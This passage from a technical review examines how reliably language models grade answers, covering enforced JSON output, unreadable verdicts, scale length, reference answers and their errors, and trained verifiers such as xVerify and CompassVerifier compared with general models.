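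Evidence on how enforcing JSON affects accuracy comes from tasks other than grading, and it conflicts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separated the effect of requesting JSON from the effect of enforcing it. The request changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcement then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for GPT-OSS-20B (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. But in *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested agents that take orders, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 36.0% with a schema, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy of the other three models changed by 2 points or less.

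The two Llama results differ, which suggests that the loss depends on the task or the details of the schema, not only on the model. Anyone who wants to enforce a schema should first test the grader with and without it on some labelled answers. Such a test can mislead if the token limit is too low. In an early result in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B scored only 27% because a token limit had cut off its reasoning.

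Enforcing the reply format may be unnecessary with a capable grader. In the cybersecurity audit, the grader made 486,620 calls, and at least 99.99% of its replies were valid JSON. Older and smaller models were less dependable. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) asked 37 models for verdicts on the same 15 items in four formats. Most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters could put a verdict in double brackets or include a JSON object somewhere in the reply. Only a few consistently returned JSON with no other text, and results were also inconsistent when the verdict had to come at the end.

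Biskupski and Kleber then dropped the models that produced valid JSON in fewer than 90% of replies, which left 30. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also had trouble with the format, leaving out closing brackets and adding stray spaces. They did not want to lose such a strong model, so they rewrote the parser to accept these mistakes. That was reasonable, but it shows that parse failures depend on the parser as well as the grader.

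A faulty parser can also read the wrong verdict without reporting any failure. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program searched each reply for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Since the second word contains the first, the program read every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". The researchers became suspicious when a model with only 1.5 billion parameters appeared to answer every trivia question correctly. They fixed the parser by matching whole words and testing for "INCORRECT" first. The FrontierScience format avoids the problem if the program searches for the whole phrase "VERDICT: CORRECT", which does not occur inside "VERDICT: INCORRECT".

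### When the software finds no verdict

Evaluators who do have parse failures usually drop those responses or count them as incorrect. Either choice can bias the score. Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and that every verdict the software can read is right:

| Unreadable verdicts on correct answers | Unreadable verdicts on wrong answers | Score if dropped | Score if counted as incorrect |
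|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 60% | 54% |
| 5% | 20% | 64% | 57% |
| 20% | 5% | 56% | 48% |

Dropping the failures gives the true score of 60% only when they are equally common among correct and wrong answers. If long, confused responses cause the failures, they are probably more common among wrong answers, and dropping them raises the score, as in the second row. Counting failures as incorrect lowers the score in every row, because the model loses credit for correct answers whose verdicts the software could not read.

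Comparisons between models become unfair when one model's answers cause more grading failures than another's. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) gives an extreme example from a benchmark of 3,772 questions about medicines. One mode of the DrugClaw system wrote long prose with many claims, and judges gave unreadable verdicts on 47% to 50% of its answers, compared with 30% to 35% for another mode. The first mode had the better overall score when the researchers dropped the unreadable verdicts, but the second did when they counted them as "No". DrugClaw ranked above its competitors under both rules.

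Unreadable replies are usually rarer than that, and a small number may do little harm. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had seven models check 250 responses from the VerifyBench of Yan and colleagues. Of the 52,500 judgments, 94.2% were readable. Most of the failures came from the smallest model, whose output was unreadable 23% of the time. The researchers calculated each model's error rate with the failures dropped, then with them counted as positive, and then with them counted as negative. For five of the seven models, how the failures were treated changed the error rate by less than 2 percentage points, and the largest change was about 6 points.

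*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports failure rates below 3% for every judge that had to give a score from 1 to 10. More than half of the failures were scores written in words instead of digits, or replies that ended before the score. The researchers dropped all the failures after checking that each kind was about equally common in the conditions they were comparing. That check is more informative than a low overall rate, because failures that are similar across conditions largely cancel out.

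Even a modest share of unreadable replies can matter when the effect under study is small. *AMEL* (2026), which measured how earlier messages in a conversation shift a model's judgments, excluded 7.09% of replies as unreadable and estimated an effect of −0.17 standard deviations. The effect shrank to −0.025 when the missing replies were filled in the least favourable way, and grew to −0.32 when they were filled in the most favourable way. These assumptions are extreme, but they show how much the result depended on the excluded replies.

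The same calculation works for a benchmark score. In the second row of the table above, the software cannot read the verdicts on 3 correct and 8 wrong answers. Counting all 11 as incorrect gives 57%, and counting all 11 as correct gives 68%. If the readable verdicts are right, the true score lies between the two. Rerunning the grader on these 11 or reading them by hand narrows the range.

Refusals should be recorded separately from formatting errors, because a provider's safety filter may stop a grader before it judges anything. Bellibatlu and colleagues do this, and leave refusals out when they compare a judge's verdicts under two wordings. If a refusal counted as a third label, a judge that refused every item would seem perfectly consistent. But leaving refusals out means that different judges are assessed on different items, so the team also compares them on only the items that all of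 them answered.

Dropping cases where the grader gives no readable verdict is harder to defend when the purpose is to test the grader itself. A grader that gives readable verdicts only on easy responses would look better than one that gives them on all responses. These failures should count against the grader, or at least be reported beside its accuracy.

### Two labels or a longer scale

A grader that can reply only "correct" or "incorrect" must mark every partly right answer as one or the other. A longer scale allows partial credit, but it also has more boundaries where a small change in judgment can change the score. A scale from 1 to 5 has four, compared with one for two labels. This is one reason rewording the prompt affected the 1 to 5 ratings most in JudgeSense.

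Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found that Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders less often when it had more labels to choose from. The model graded students' short answers to science questions using a reference answer and a rubric. With two labels, it matched the human grade 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. With five labels, which included "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant", it matched 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34. The most common error was confusing "correct" with "partially correct".

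Some loss of accuracy is inevitable with five labels because there are more ways to be wrong. Kappa was also lower, so chance agreement does not explain all of the loss. But confusing "contradictory" with "irrelevant" counts as an error with five labels, even though the answer would be marked "incorrect" either way with two. The drop therefore does not show that the five-label grader was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

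More labels also made repeat runs agree less often. Deng and colleagues ran the grader ten times on each answer and kept a grade only if enough runs agreed. The other answers would have gone to a human. At the strictest setting, the two-label grader kept grades for 85.6% of the answers, with 81.1% accuracy, while the five-label grader kept grades for only 54%, with 64.1% accuracy.

A grading scale's range can affect how closely models agree with people, even when the scales allow the same level of detail. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions, so they could express 74 out of 100 as 3.7 out of 5. The intraclass correlation between the models' average score and the students', which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.853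 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale.

These differences were small, and the best scale depended on the task. The 0 to 100 scale did best for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the 0 to 10 scale did best for rating chatbot answers. Each task had only 25 items, so those rankings are uncertain. The students' scores also changed with the scale, so the results do not show that the models themselves judged better from 0 to 5. Each model gave nearly equivalent scores on all three scales where the criterion was clear, and its scores varied more on open-ended tasks. This suggests that the range would matter little for checking most short answers.

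Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 and found that neither was consistently better. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings in all four of its settings, while the effect on Qwen2.5-3B was mixed. Ratings were more repeatable in seven of the eight settings, but they also matched the judge's written critique less often in seven. Graders of computer-science exams have also given scores that contradict their written comments.

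Evaluators often convert a longer scale to two labels, and the rule they use can decide the result. The judges in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) assess how AI agents use software tools, and can give 0, 0.5 or 1. When the researchers reduced these scores to two labels, they counted every 0.5 as agreeing with the correct label. Judges that often gave 0.5 gained the most, and the new ranking had almost no relation to the old one (a correlation of 0.03). The researchers conclude that the middle score carries useful information about uncertainty. The change in ranking alone does not prove that, since any rule that rewards hedging would favour the judges that hedge most.

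Another way to give partial credit is to split the standard into several criteria and ask for a yes or no on each. Asking about all of them in a single call is cheaper, but Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in seven of their eight settings and made repeat runs agree less often, also in seven of the eight. Qwen2.5-3B also marked more criteria as met when it was given the whole list, especially those in the first half or the middle. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

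## Grading with and without a reference answer

A grader with a reference answer only has to decide whether the response's answer matches it. Without one, the grader must solve the problem itself, find a mistake in the working, or trust the response. In the three-mass problem, matching takes a line or two of algebra, while solving takes a full page of derivation. For mathematics problems without a reference, Yan and colleagues instruct the grader only to analyse the problem and "try to tell" whether the answer is correct.

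Much of the evidence for unstable verdicts comes from judges that had no reference answer, including those studied by Ayyagari, Yagubyan and Bellibatlu. One might argue that most instability occurs only in that setting. The argument is that comparing two short answers is usually easy, so a grader with a reference would nearly always reach the same verdict. Without a reference, the verdict would depend on whether the grader can solve the problem, and a grader that can solve it only some of the time would change its verdict from run to run.

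If a grader checking a correct response works out the right answer in 70% of runs and accepts the response only in those runs, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If the same grader has a reference and makes the comparison correctly in 98% of runs, two runs will disagree about 4% of the time. A missing reference can also cause stable errors, if the grader makes the same mistake in every run.

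### Judges that cannot answer the question

The second premise has good support. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 responses from six models to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning, and had human experts mark them. Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with a correct one written by a person. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), separately for questions the judge had itself answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

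| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

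On questions the judge could not answer, its verdicts without a reference were little better than chance. Giving it a human answer as a reference raised kappa by 0.47 to 0.65 on these questions, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 on questions it could answer. Having the judge write its own answer first helped little or not at all when that answer was wrong, so the benefit depends on having a correct answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) likewise found that models could grade accurately with a reference even when they had answered the question wrongly.

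Mathematics shows a similar pattern. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models pairs of worked solutions without a reference answer. Each model had to say whether both solutions were correct, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was. Llama 3.1 70B, the best judge overall, was right on 90% of pairs from GSM8K (school word problems), 74% from AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice quantitative problems) and 61% from MATH (competition problems).

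The judges were weakest at detecting wrong answers. The four best were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct, and did worst when both were wrong. When exactly one solution was correct, Llama's accuracy was 78% on GSM8K, 66% on AQUA-RAT and 72% on MATH. These figures do not follow the datasets' order of difficulty, so much of the overall decline on harder problems seems to come from there being more pairs with two wrong solutions.

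The judges also favoured solutions from stronger models. When only the weaker model's solution was correct, a judge's accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly. The researchers could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from stylistic features such as sequences of parts of speech. But problems that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right are unusual, and a strong judge may make the same mistake as the strong model. The study does not separate these explanations. A correct reference would help in either case, because the judge could see which final answer was right.

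Without a reference, judges also tend to trust responses too much. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found this in three languages. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and human labels on a subset generally supported the changes. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings without a reference varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale.

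### Taking the official answer away

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested how much judges depend on each part of a rubric. The test used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects from physics to Chinese composition. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. Lin added an empty sheet and a sheet of official answers. The same six combinations of model and effort then each graded all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 verdicts.

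The judges had the official answer and the scoring criteria wherever the examiners had published them. They always gave the empty sheet zero, and they gave the official answers an average of 99% of full marks. On the six model-written sheets, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. The remaining variance came from particular judges being more or less generous to particular answers. Two more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave very similar scores.

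Lin measures agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers:

ICC = σ²ₐ / (σ²ₐ + σ²ⱼ + σ²ₑ)

Here σ²ₐ is the variance between answers, σ²ⱼ is the variance between the judges' average scores, and σ²ₑ is the remaining variance. With one run per judge, the six judges had an ICC of 0.922.

The ICC can fall because judges disagree more, or because they give all the answers similar scores. Halving the differences between answers reduces σ²ₐ to a quarter of its value, which would lower an ICC of 0.90 to 0.69 even if the judges disagreed no more than before. On six questions for which the examiners had published no scoring criteria, and usually no official answer, the ICC was only 0.466 because the judges gave every answer nearly the same score. They disagreed by about as much as on most other questions.

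Those six were mostly writing tasks, which may be hard to tell apart for other reasons. Lin therefore had the judges regrade the same answers to 12 of the other questions with less guidance. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference (the ICC was 0.888, compared with 0.880 before). Removing the official answer as well lowered the ICC to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. More reasoning effort now helped, bringing the judges' scores closer to those they had agreed on with the full rubric.

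The effect of removing the official answer depended on whether the judge could work out the answer itself. Scores on a mathematics question and a civics question still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before. On questions that a judge could only check against the official answer, the spread of scores fell to about a third of its earlier value. The argument from matching and solving predicts this difference.

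The experiment is small, though. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer to remove, and only five of the 12 clearly separated the six writers to begin with. The judges came from two model families. No human graded the answers, so high agreement shows only that the judges were consistent, and an examiner might have given different marks. The judges were capable recent models, so the title's claim that grading does not need intelligence may not hold for much weaker models.

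### Does a reference make repeat runs agree?

Lin's ICC compares different judges, and the judges ran only once in the reduced-guidance tests, so these results provide little evidence about how verdicts vary between repeat runs. Krumdick and colleagues took the majority of five runs, which hides most of that variation. Neither experiment tests the third premise directly.

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade 998 answers to general-knowledge questions twice, using reference answers. With two labels, its scores differed by an average of 0.0183 between runs, so about 1.8% of the verdicts changed. Ayyagari's four judges had no references, and three of them were less consistent than this. But the fourth, Claude Haiku 4.5, was more consistent, and the two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only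 suggestive.

Verdicts can be stable even without a reference answer. Judges' repeat scores varied less on Lin's six questions without scoring criteria than on any other group of questions, because the judges gave every answer about 85%.

Having a reference does not always prevent variation either. Qwen2.5-72B had references on the harder part of Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, yet its accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. The first premise fails there because many answers are hard to compare. The argument is therefore sound for questions with short, clear answers that the grader would struggle to find on its own. It is weaker when the grader can easily solve the problem, when the grader makes the same mistake every time, or when it is unclear what counts as the same answer.

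### References for open-ended tasks

Many tasks have no single correct answer, but a good example response, or reference, can still help a judge. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose between two responses to instructions from five datasets. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote most of the references. Accuracy is the share of choices that matched human preferences, averaged over both orders of the responses.

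| Prompts | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| From LLMBar, an earlier benchmark | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| From HREF, another earlier benchmark | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| By Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The first two pairs of prompts supply the reference but give little guidance on using it, and accuracy rises by only about 2 points. The new prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference, study how the reference fulfils the instruction, and discourage content that goes beyond it. Accuracy then rises by more than 5 points. Average agreement between judges also rises, from 76.6% to 81.4%, which supports the idea that references reduce disagreement.

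The gain varied between datasets. On MT-Bench, the new prompt scored 76.7%, compared with 76.5% for the HREF prompt without a reference. The differences were largest on a set of deliberately misleading responses and on HREF's own data. Because GPT-4o was a better model than the judges, its references also gave them knowledge they lacked. Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o itself judged better with high-quality references written by people.

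A reference can make grading worse if the judge treats it as the only acceptable response. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Showing them the article made their error reports more precise, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. Judges given the reference without the article did no better than judges given only the summary under test. Two accurate summaries can include different facts, so a difference from the reference is poor evidence of an error. The same team found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer.

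Worked solutions raise a similar problem, because a solution may show only one of several valid methods. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) cites at least two studies in which reference answers made grading worse, especially on multi-step problems, perhaps because the grader was more likely to reject other ways of expressing the same idea. *SciEx* (2024), however, found that reference answers generally improved grading of university-level science exams.

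### Wrong and incomplete references

The main objection to relying on a reference is that it may be wrong. A grader that faithfully matches answers to a wrong reference will reject correct answers in every run. The problem is not rare in older benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

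They also measured the damage by giving judges references that people had edited to contain a mistake. These are the judges' overall kappas against the experts, on questions that GPT-4o could answer:

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
| Correct, written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

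A subtly wrong reference was much worse than none, mainly because it led judges to reject correct responses. An unrelated reference did no such harm, presumably because the judges could detect that it did not apply. False solutions were similarly harmful in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study.

Incomplete references cause similar errors. A question may have several correct answers when the reference lists only one, or its answer may have changed since the benchmark appeared. In development tests on 624 answers, Feng, Zhang and Chen found that a grader using references wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. So a match is good evidence that an answer is correct, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

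Their own grader, FactForm, uses this difference. It accepts an answer that matches the reference and contains no serious factual error. Otherwise, it consults a note written from Wikipedia passages. It searches for these passages using only the question, so the answer being graded cannot influence which evidence it finds. On new questions, FactForm's average error on correct answers was 0.082, compared with 0.198 for a grader that had only the references and two labels. On wrong answers, FactForm's average error was higher, 0.073 compared with 0.027. It therefore accepts more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The method suits factual questions better than original mathematics problems, whose answers are unlikely to be in an encyclopedia.

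### When the grader disagrees with the reference

A grader may also recognize that a reference looks wrong and ignore it. Krumdick and colleagues sometimes saw judges do this, although most of the verdicts that departed from a wrong reference were simple reasoning errors. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with 13 general-purpose models and questions from four datasets. For each question, they replaced the reference with a false one and wrote two responses, one matching the original and one matching the replacement. The grader was supposed to accept whichever response matched the reference it was given.

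Some replacements were plausible, such as another famous goalkeeper in place of Gianluigi Buffon. Others were random answers of the same type from the same dataset, such as the name of someone who had never played football. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each grader lost on two of the datasets, SciQ (science questions) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google).

| Grader | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible |
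|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 33.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 24.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

With random replacements on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 49.8%, close to the 50% that a grader would score by rejecting everything. The most common failure across the graders was rejecting a response that matched the false reference. Llama's accuracy fell to 36.2%, so it must also have accepted at least 28% of the true answers that contradicted the reference.

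The graders' own knowledge seems to cause the loss in accuracy. Graders lost almost no accuracy when the replacement was their own mistaken answer to the question. They lost more when the replacement was a famous person, and less on questions about fast-changing facts, where a model has less reason to be confident in what it learned in training.

Lee and colleagues' results do not support their broad claim that this is a fundamental limitation of language-model judges. Larger models were not reliably better, but GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one. Asking an ordinary model to reason did not have the same effect. On SciQ, it increased GPT-4o's loss with random replacements from 48.7 to 66.2 points but reduced its loss with plausible ones from 22.0 to 17.8. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced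 both original losses, to 34.1 and 20.2 points respectively. The wording of the prompt can therefore determine whether the grader follows the reference or its own knowledge, so a reference that conflicts with that knowledge can make verdicts unstable.

Real errors in references probably resemble the plausible replacements more than the random ones, and conflicts of any kind are less common in ordinary use. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one mistake, where the grader accepted a true answer to a different reading of an ambiguous question. *Task Matters* (2025) also found cases in which GPT-4o favoured its own knowledge over the reference. It warns that newer models may be worse, because GPT-5.2 had trouble with conflicting information in other tasks. This is weaker evidence than Lee and colleagues' direct test of GPT-5 as a grader.

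A grader that overrules a wrong reference can give the right verdict on a single response, but it makes the benchmark harder to correct. If the grader always follows the reference, replacing a faulty one and grading again fixes all the verdicts that depended on it. If the grader overrules it for some responses and not others, two models that give the same answer may receive different marks. It is safer for the grader to follow the reference in its verdict and report any suspected mistake in a separate field, so that a person can check the reference once for all the models under test.

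## Accuracy on short technical answers, compared with trained checkers

With a sound reference answer, a good general-purpose grader now judges ordinary short answers in mathematics and science correctly about 96% to 99% of the time. It is right about 87% to 91% of the time on answers selected because they are hard to judge. In 2025, trained checkers were much more accurate on these hard cases, but a small general-purpose model has since caught up with most of them.

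### Tests of a 2026 model

In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) ran GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on 8,295 responses from three benchmarks: Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench (its ordinary and hard parts), VerifierBench, and SCI-VerifyBench, which covers mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. The researchers used the prompts published with the benchmarks and compared the results with published scores for trained checkers.

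Two of those checkers are newer than xVerify and CompassVerifier. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a checker to reason briefly before giving its verdict. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) trained one that can run Python code to check a calculation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Checker | Type | VerifyBench (Yan et al.), ordinary | VerifyBench (Yan et al.), hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
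|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | General | 96.3 | 90.3 | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 95.4 | 90.4 | 83.6 | 87.8 |
| xVerify-8B | Trained | 92.0 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Trained | 92.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 90.8 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | Trained | – | 90.3 | 86.3 | 93.0 |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | Trained | 96.6 | 91.9 | 89.7 | – |
| Math-Verify | Rules | 67.0 | 76.0 | 60.3 | 59.9 |

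GPT-5.4-Mini matched CompassVerifier-32B on VerifierBench, a benchmark built by CompassVerifier's developers, and may have been slightly ahead. CompassVerifier's 90.8% is the unweighted average of four subject scores, while GPT-5.4-Mini's score counts every response equally. When Zheng and colleagues reran CompassVerifier-32B on the same benchmark, it scored 89.9%.

Qwen3-4B, a much smaller general model, averaged 89.3%, almost the same as CompassVerifier-32B's 89.4%. Its prompt, which Zhao and colleagues had refined on other data, probably helped. In the CoSineVerifier paper, with a different prompt, Qwen3-4B scored only 80.3% on the hard part of VerifyBench.

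Differences of a few points between checkers in this table are not reliable, because the scores that papers report for the same checker differ by more than that. CompassVerifier-32B scores 78.0% on SCI-VerifyBench in the SCI-Verifier paper, 85.3% in the CoSineVerifier paper and 86.2% in Zhao and colleagues' table. The papers used different prompts and other settings, and it is unclear which difference matters most.

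The labels also limit what these benchmarks can measure. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 responses, 20 from each set, on which their best system disagreed with the official label. They attributed 53 of the disagreements to ambiguous questions, multiple valid answers or doubtful labels, and 27 to the system. They were judging their own system, but if they are roughly right, a perfect grader could score little higher than the low 90s.

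### Ordinary answers

Random samples give a better idea of typical accuracy than benchmarks of hard cases. In *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast compared extracted final answers with references, and its verdicts matched human judgment on 99% of 1,000 randomly chosen items. Luong and colleagues' olympiad grader did equally well. In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026), the older Qwen2.5-14B agreed with the official rule-based checkers on all 100 responses to science and competition mathematics questions. With only 100 responses, the true disagreement rate could still be up to about 3%.

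Accuracy was slightly lower on the ordinary part of VerifyBench, where Feng and colleagues found that GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged about 96% of the 2,000 responses correctly.

With the same prompt, some general models agree with human labels much less than others. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, compared ten graders on 50 hand-labelled answers to reading-comprehension questions. The prompt, identical for all ten, allowed paraphrases and partial matches and required a reply of 1 or 0. Kappas against the human labels ranged from 0.401 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.920 for three graders: Qwen 3.6 Plus, GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort.

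If about half of the answers were correct, a kappa of 0.920 means 2 disagreements in 50, and 0.401 means about 15. The test is therefore precise enough to show that Llama was worse than the leading models, but not to rank the leaders. GPT-5.4-mini with low reasoning effort scored 0.880, about one answer away from 0.920. Price did not reliably indicate quality, since GLM-5.1 cost almost six times as much per input token as Qwen 3.6 Plus and scored 0.880.

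Llama's result may be due more to the prompt than to the model. Llama 3.3 70B judged 94.8% of the ordinary VerifyBench responses correctly when Feng and colleagues let it reason before giving its verdict.

### How trained checkers are built

Developers of a trained checker need many responses with reliable labels, including enough of the cases that checkers get wrong. For xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models to questions from 24 benchmarks. They varied the instructions to the models, for example by asking for reasoning or a fixed answer format, so that the responses would vary.

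GPT-4o then labelled a selection of these responses twice, with a different prompt each time. For the training data, people checked only the harder mathematics problems and the responses whose two labels differed. They checked every item in the two test sets.

The team also created new examples by altering existing ones. GPT-4o wrote three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical answer, so that the checker would learn to accept them. For other examples, the team changed option labels from letters to Roman numerals, added irrelevant options, or rephrased the sentence that stated the final answer. The team then fine-tuned 14 models on the final training set of 43,204 examples.

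Liu and colleagues used a similar approach for CompassVerifier but focused more on known errors. Experts reviewed 5,000 labelled responses and recorded why checkers had failed on them. The team grouped these reasons into more than 20 categories and wrote templates for generating new examples of each. DeepSeek-V3 also produced up to three alternative forms of each formula, and a computer algebra program confirmed that they were equivalent.

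To prepare CompassVerifier for unfamiliar inputs, the team paraphrased the grading prompts and cut parts of the long reasoning in some responses. The error-based and formula-based examples each improved accuracy by more than two points.

xVerify and CompassVerifier normally return a verdict at once. The two newer checkers learned to work through the comparison first. Their developers began with examples of short, successful reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. SCI-Verifier's reward included a penalty for very long replies.

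CoSineVerifier's reward encouraged tool use. A correct verdict scored 1.5 points if the checker had used a tool and 1 point if it had not. A wrong verdict scored 0 with a tool and −0.5 without one. During training with this reward, accuracy on the responses where the checker used a tool rose from 76.9% to 90.0%. The reward also encourages unnecessary code runs, but the checker's replies stayed short, averaging 95 tokens.

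### Why GPT-4o scored 96% on one dataset and 76% on another

The xVerify and CompassVerifier teams each tested GPT-4o against their own checkers and got very different results. For xVerify, Chen and colleagues used the two test sets described earlier, one of which contains unfamiliar data from seven benchmarks. GPT-4o gave its verdicts without reasoning.

| Checker | Accuracy, test set | Accuracy, unfamiliar data | Accuracy, unfamiliar mathematics | F1, unfamiliar mathematics |
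|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 65.9% | 55.5% | 87.7% | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% | 0.879 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 96.9% | 95.5% | 91.9% | 0.800 |
| xVerify-7B | 97.5% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 0.879 |
| xVerify-14B | 97.2% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 0.902 |

The best xVerify model beat GPT-4o by only about half a point on the unfamiliar data, or about 30 of the 6,468 responses. More impressively, a model with half a billion parameters came within a point of GPT-4o. Math-Verify's low overall scores are partly unfair because it is designed for mathematics, and the data include multiple-choice and text answers.

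GPT-4o's F1 on mathematics fell from 0.953 on the test set to 0.879 on the unfamiliar data, although its accuracy fell by only one point. The main reason is that a smaller share of the unfamiliar mathematics responses were correct, only about a fifth compared with a little under half in the test set, judging from the published scores. F1 does not count correct rejections, so the same error rate lowers it more when most responses are wrong. At its test-set error rate, GPT-4o's F1 on the unfamiliar data would still have fallen to about 0.91.

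On VerifierBench, general models did much worse. These are accuracies in percent, again without reasoning:

| Checker | Mathematics | Science | Average of four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.9 | 83.2 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6 | 88.4 | 81.1 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 61.7 | 86.3 | 79.8 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 79.4 | 87.9 | 87.5 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1 | 91.8 | 90.8 |

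Most of the gap between GPT-4o's two scores comes from how Liu and colleagues chose the responses. They started with more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, judged each response, and the team discarded those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the remaining responses with several prompts. Those on which its verdicts agreed went into the training data, and human annotators labelled the rest. The 2,817 test items come mainly from the human-labelled responses.

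Such a benchmark cannot measure how often a grader is wrong in normal use. When three checkers disagree about whether a response is correct, at most two of them can be right, so their average accuracy on disputed responses cannot exceed 67%, however good they are in general. The three Qwen2.5 models averaged 60% on VerifierBench. (The limit is looser for mathematics, where Math-Verify also had a vote.)

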